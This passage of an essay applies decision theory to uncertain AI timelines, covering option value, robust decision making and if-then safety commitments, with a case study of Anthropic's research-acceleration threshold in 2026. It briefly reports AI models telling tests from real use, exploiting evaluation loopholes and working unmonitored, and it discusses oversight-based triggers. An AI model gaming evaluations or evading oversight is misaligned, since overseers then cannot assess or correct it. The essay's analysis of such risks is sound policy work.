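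A stranger fault of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the decision. If the ministry also considers a reckless Plan C, which loses 10 if AI comes early and gains 13 if it comes late, the largest regret for A rises from 6 to 11, because the ministry could have had 13 instead of 2. The largest regret stays at 10 for B and is 20 for C. Under the rule, the ministry now chooses B over A, although the payoffs of both plans are unchanged.

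In practice, a ministry usually knows enough to rule out some probabilities. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied a version of maximin that compares plans by their worst *expected* payoff over a range of probabilities. Over the wide range of 3% to 65% from the earlier table of priors, Plan A's worst expected payoff is 2.24 and Plan B's is 2.8, so B is better under this rule. B is also better under minimax regret, with a maximum regret of 4.4 over the same range, compared with 5.5 for A. The case for A therefore depended on treating early arrival as possibly certain, which few forecasters believe.

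Greenblatt objects to acting on ranges, partly because a wide range can fail to rank the options. He would rather use his best estimate and allow for the chance that his model is wrong. Maximin and minimax regret avoid the ranking problem because they always select an option, but their selection still depends on the range's endpoints.

If the ministry can divide its money and the payoffs scale with spending, an equal split between Plans A and B is better than either plan alone. The payoff is then 5 whether AI comes early or late. With a 30% chance of early arrival, that is 0.6 less than Plan B's expected payoff. Giving up that much to avoid depending on the date seems reasonable for a government that can't defend its 30% estimate to the public.

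### One person and a whole community

A community can prepare for several dates at once, but one person can seldom split a career into shares of 44%, 37% and 19%, and usually has no reason to. A single worker hardly changes the total effort on any period, so returns don't diminish much over one career. That person is in much the same position as Kelly's gambler with one dollar, and should choose the kind of work that most needs another worker.

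Suppose the first allocation table gives the best split for 100 people working on AI risk, but 70 now prepare for early arrival, 20 for the middle period and 10 for late arrival. Dividing each period's product by the number of people gives 56 ÷ 70 = 0.8 for the early period and 2.4 for each of the others. The next person would therefore do three times as much good in either of the later periods, even though early arrival should get the largest share overall.

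Personal circumstances also matter. Delaney tentatively suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's timeline. He admits that this is still a single date, but adds that people with the same forecast should specialise in different dates. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs can act if AI comes very soon, while high-school students mostly can't and would do better to prepare for later dates.

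Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early arrival, while specialists already working on AI risk may be betting on it rather than just hedging. According to Wiblin, Ord also wants governments to build institutions and treaties, which may take many years. Some readers of his essay dispute his claim about specialists, since much research on the wider effects of AI assumes there will be plenty of time. Ord says it is hard to know how all this work is divided between early and late arrival, and Delaney suggests that someone find out. Until someone does, people choosing a career have to guess whether work on early or late arrival is short of people.

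## Plans that change when evidence arrives

Hedging between early and late arrival still requires effort now. Planners can instead delay the expensive measures until the evidence improves. This saves a lot if strong AI is far off, but the evidence may come too late for the measures to help.

### What waiting is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, a small expected profit isn't enough reason to build now.

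Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, a company that builds today expects revenue worth $2,200, for a profit of $600. A company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773. Waiting is better because the company avoids being stuck with a factory that earns $100 a year. If it could sell an unwanted factory for the full $1,600, or if it expected to learn nothing from waiting, it would have no reason to delay.

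The same reasoning applies to a precaution against strong AI. Suppose the precaution costs 10, and that going without it costs 100 if a need for it arises, which has a 30% chance. Acting now costs 10, and never acting costs 30 on average. Someone who waits pays nothing if no need arises. If one does, they pay 10 when they see it in time and 100 when they don't. If *q* is the chance that a real need shows itself too late to act, then

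expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × [(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × 100] = 3 + 27*q*

This is below 10 only if *q* is below 7 ÷ 27, or about 26%. Changing one assumption at a time moves the limit a long way:

| Assumption changed | Waiting beats acting now if *q* is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26% |
| The chance of a need is 10% | 100% |
| The chance of a need is 50% | 11% |
| Going without the precaution costs 1,000 | 2.4% |
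| Half the cost of the precaution is recoverable if no need arises | 13% |
| All of it is recoverable if no need arises | Waiting never wins |

The last two rows illustrate Arrow and Fisher's point about irreversibility. A ministry can reassign staff it hired too early, so it has little reason to delay hiring. It has more reason to delay a law that would be hard to repeal. But a catastrophe is also irreversible, which is why the limit falls to 2.4% when the possible loss is ten times larger. An argument for delay is incomplete if it counts the irreversible costs of acting but not those of waiting.

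A forecaster can't look up either *q* or the date of strong AI, but *q* is a different quantity that depends on how much warning people get. Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no fire alarm implies that *q* is high for anyone who waits until everybody agrees.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this choice on a large scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts helped with the report, including nominees from over 30 countries. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

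Entrenchment is worse than wasted effort, since a bad rule can block a better one. Suppose entrenchment raises the cost of acting now from 10 to 20, while a better-informed measure would still cost 10 later. Waiting is then better for any *q* below 63%. But waiting doesn't always bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. If that continues, *q* will rise as AI improves.

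People who favour evidence-based policy can point to some early mistakes. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. A rule aimed at the wrong models would burden developers without protecting anyone.

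Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this line of thought in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argued that a high standard of proof sounds neutral but favours delay, and that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the evidence and decide what to study. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report on AI systems.

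Their reply is strongest when the people asking for proof also control access to it. It leaves open which expensive measures a government should take before the proof arrives, but the rules they suggest are cheap and should lower *q*. California moved in this direction a year after the veto, when Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

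### Testing a plan against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a planning method called robust decision making. Analysts usually agree on a forecast and then look for the plan that does best under it. With this method, they instead start with a plan and use a computer to test it in thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing how likely each one is. They then look for what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan and test it again.

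RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California that didn't know how the climate would change. The agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when the region became much drier, less rain soaked into the ground and water imports fell sharply. The agency could then look for measures that would help in those conditions, and watch for signs that the conditions were developing, without settling on one climate forecast.

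The precaution against strong AI can serve as a small example. Suppose it takes a year to put in place, but a ministry that spends 2 now on drafting rules and training staff could do it in three months:

| Plan | No need arises | Need with 18 months' warning | Need with 6 months' warning | Need with 1 month's warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
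| Prepare, then wait | 2 | 12 | 12 | 102 |

Waiting without preparing fails whenever the warning is shorter than a year, while preparing and then waiting fails only when it is shorter than three months. A ministry that prepares first has to judge whether it would get three months' notice, but it no longer has to know the year in which strong AI will arrive. If 40% of needs come with less than a year's warning and 10% with less than three months', waiting costs 13.8 on average, acting now costs 10, and preparing and then waiting costs 7.7.

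Those percentages are invented, and robust decision making still requires some judgement of this kind. A ministry that finds its plan would fail with only a month's warning still has to decide whether so short a warning is likely enough to justify paying to prepare for it. The analysts also choose which futures to include and what counts as failure, and the method protects a planner much better against a wrong probability than against a future that nobody thought to include. A water agency can simulate rivers and reservoirs with models that engineers have tested, but a simulation of AI development would have to use the untested models described earlier.

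### Commitments with a trigger

A plan to prepare and then wait works only if somebody notices the warning and acts on it. Holden Karnofsky proposed a way of arranging this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance that *if* a model has a certain dangerous ability, *then* certain protections must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help from it. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company.)

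Such plans appeal to people who disagree about timelines because they can sign the same commitment. Someone who thinks the ability is thirty years away expects the promise to be almost no burden, and someone who expects the ability next year thinks the promise will matter soon. The idea has spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

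The "if" in such a commitment is a trigger, meaning a signpost to which someone has tied a specific action in advance. A usable trigger names the measurement, the dates on which someone will check it and the person who must then act. It also has to fire early enough. If the measured quantity doubles at a steady rate, then

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−(time needed to act + delay in measuring) ÷ doubling time)

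A trigger that is early enough on the current trend can be far too late if the trend speeds up. If the doubling time is five months and the planned action takes ten, the trigger must fire at a quarter of the dangerous level, or at an eighth if measurements also arrive five months late. If AI then starts to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to three months, a trigger set at an eighth fires nine months before the danger. The company hears about it five months later, which leaves four months for an action that takes ten.

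Setting the trigger lower causes more false alarms. If *f* is the chance of taking the precaution when it isn't needed, the expected cost of waiting in the earlier example becomes 3 + 27*q* + 7*f*. An extra percentage point of missed needs adds almost four times as much to the expected cost as an extra percentage point of false alarms, so the trigger should be sensitive. The formula leaves out the possibility that, after several false alarms, people will start to ignore the trigger or campaign to abolish it.

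### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company plans to manage the risks of its models, contains a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that AI improves as much in one year as it would have in two at the baseline rate. AI's own work must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress less if they also need more computing power for experiments.

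The threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" such a doubling, and in November 2026 the second verb turned out to matter. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings to the American stock market regulator record how its position changed:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
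| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not because of what it had observed from current ones |

In between, METR published its estimate of a twofold speed-up. Zvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and the policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the next day's filing, because a single model can fall short of the threshold while a company's research as a whole is on course to double its pace.

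It makes sense to let expectations count because a new model's scores can show faster progress only after the research that produced the model is over. A company that waits to observe a doubling will therefore always respond late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Acting on an expectation removes some of the delay in the formula above.

But it also brings back the problem if-then commitments were meant to avoid. People who disagree about forecasts can still agree on whether a model passed a test, but they can't settle whether a company's expectation is correct in that way. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had listed forecasts for future models among the material the company redacted. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic thought a doubling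 was slightly more likely than not or almost certain. The policy would be easier to check if "expect" meant a stated probability of a doubling by a stated date, because anyone could later compare a series of such forecasts with what happened.

It is also hard to tell what the trigger caused. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Anthropic planned that by the time it reached this point, it would have made its AI much harder to steal and would be monitoring everything inside its AI development. In the filing of 10 November, the company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model.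 UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards and not to any incident. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued.

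The dates suggest that meeting the threshold did not trigger this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's filing of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, to guard against theft. If that was the same delay, the company chose it at least two weeks before announcing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic may have acted on its general sense of the situation and reached the formal decision afterwards. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

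### How triggers fail

Anthropic's trigger may have fired late. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, almost four months before the announcement, though it added that most of the relevant researchers on both sides leaned towards thinking they had not. The schedule of checks can cause delays this long. When Anthropic introduced its risk reports, it expected to publish one every three to six months, and a quantity that doubles every five months can double between reports.

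Poor measurement adds to the delay. The threshold of 2 falls well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. When nobody can measure more precisely than that, a commitment has to specify how sure a company must be before it acts. In the example where a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, someone who can't learn more in time should act once the chance that the precaution is needed passes 10%. "Plausible" could easily mean a higher chance than that. A company that waits until the need is more likely than not would hold back at 40%, when the expected loss is four times the cost of the precaution.

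Companies can also dispute whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's trigger requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration, and in August the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. It also believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends, as Zinner recounts. Both may be true, but a company under commercial pressure could use that kind of distinction to put off a decision for a long time.

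A company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic changed the wording of several definitions in its August report. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new text on AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He expects that if any leading lab's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will modify the threshold. That would often be sensible, since companies wrote these definitions before anyone knew what the models would be like, and some thresholds may be badly placed. The weakness is that the company deciding whether the crossing was harmless is also the one that would bear the burden of acting on it.

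Outside reviewers can make it harder for a company to declare that it is below a threshold without good evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it judged the company's evidence inadequate, and would probably have rejected the conclusion without later evidence, including METR's own tests. A company that knows it will face a review like this has a reason to collect better evidence before making such a claim.

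A trigger can also measure the wrong thing, even if it fires on time. The pace of progress on easily checked tasks is only loosely related to danger, which also depends on whether people can see what AI agents are doing and stop them. A company whose research has sped up by half but whose agents work unmonitored may be in a worse position than one that has doubled its pace and kept good oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A trigger based on oversight could fire when people lose track of what agents do, regardless of how fast research is moving. Triggers based on tests of ability may never fire if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

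Finally, the action may be too weak for the danger. Karnofsky's version included delaying a model until its protections were ready. Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. A company that paused alone would lose ground to rivals who might be less careful. Amodei now wants the American government to impose common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

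One of these limits would need no trigger. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply to each such model, so nobody would have to forecast a doubling or prove that one had occurred. In the ministry's example, two or three more months of warning would save the prepared plan in some of the cases where it fails. The critic objects that Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule and decides for itself what counts as safety work. Under a law, somebody else could decide, and the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside every lab could check.
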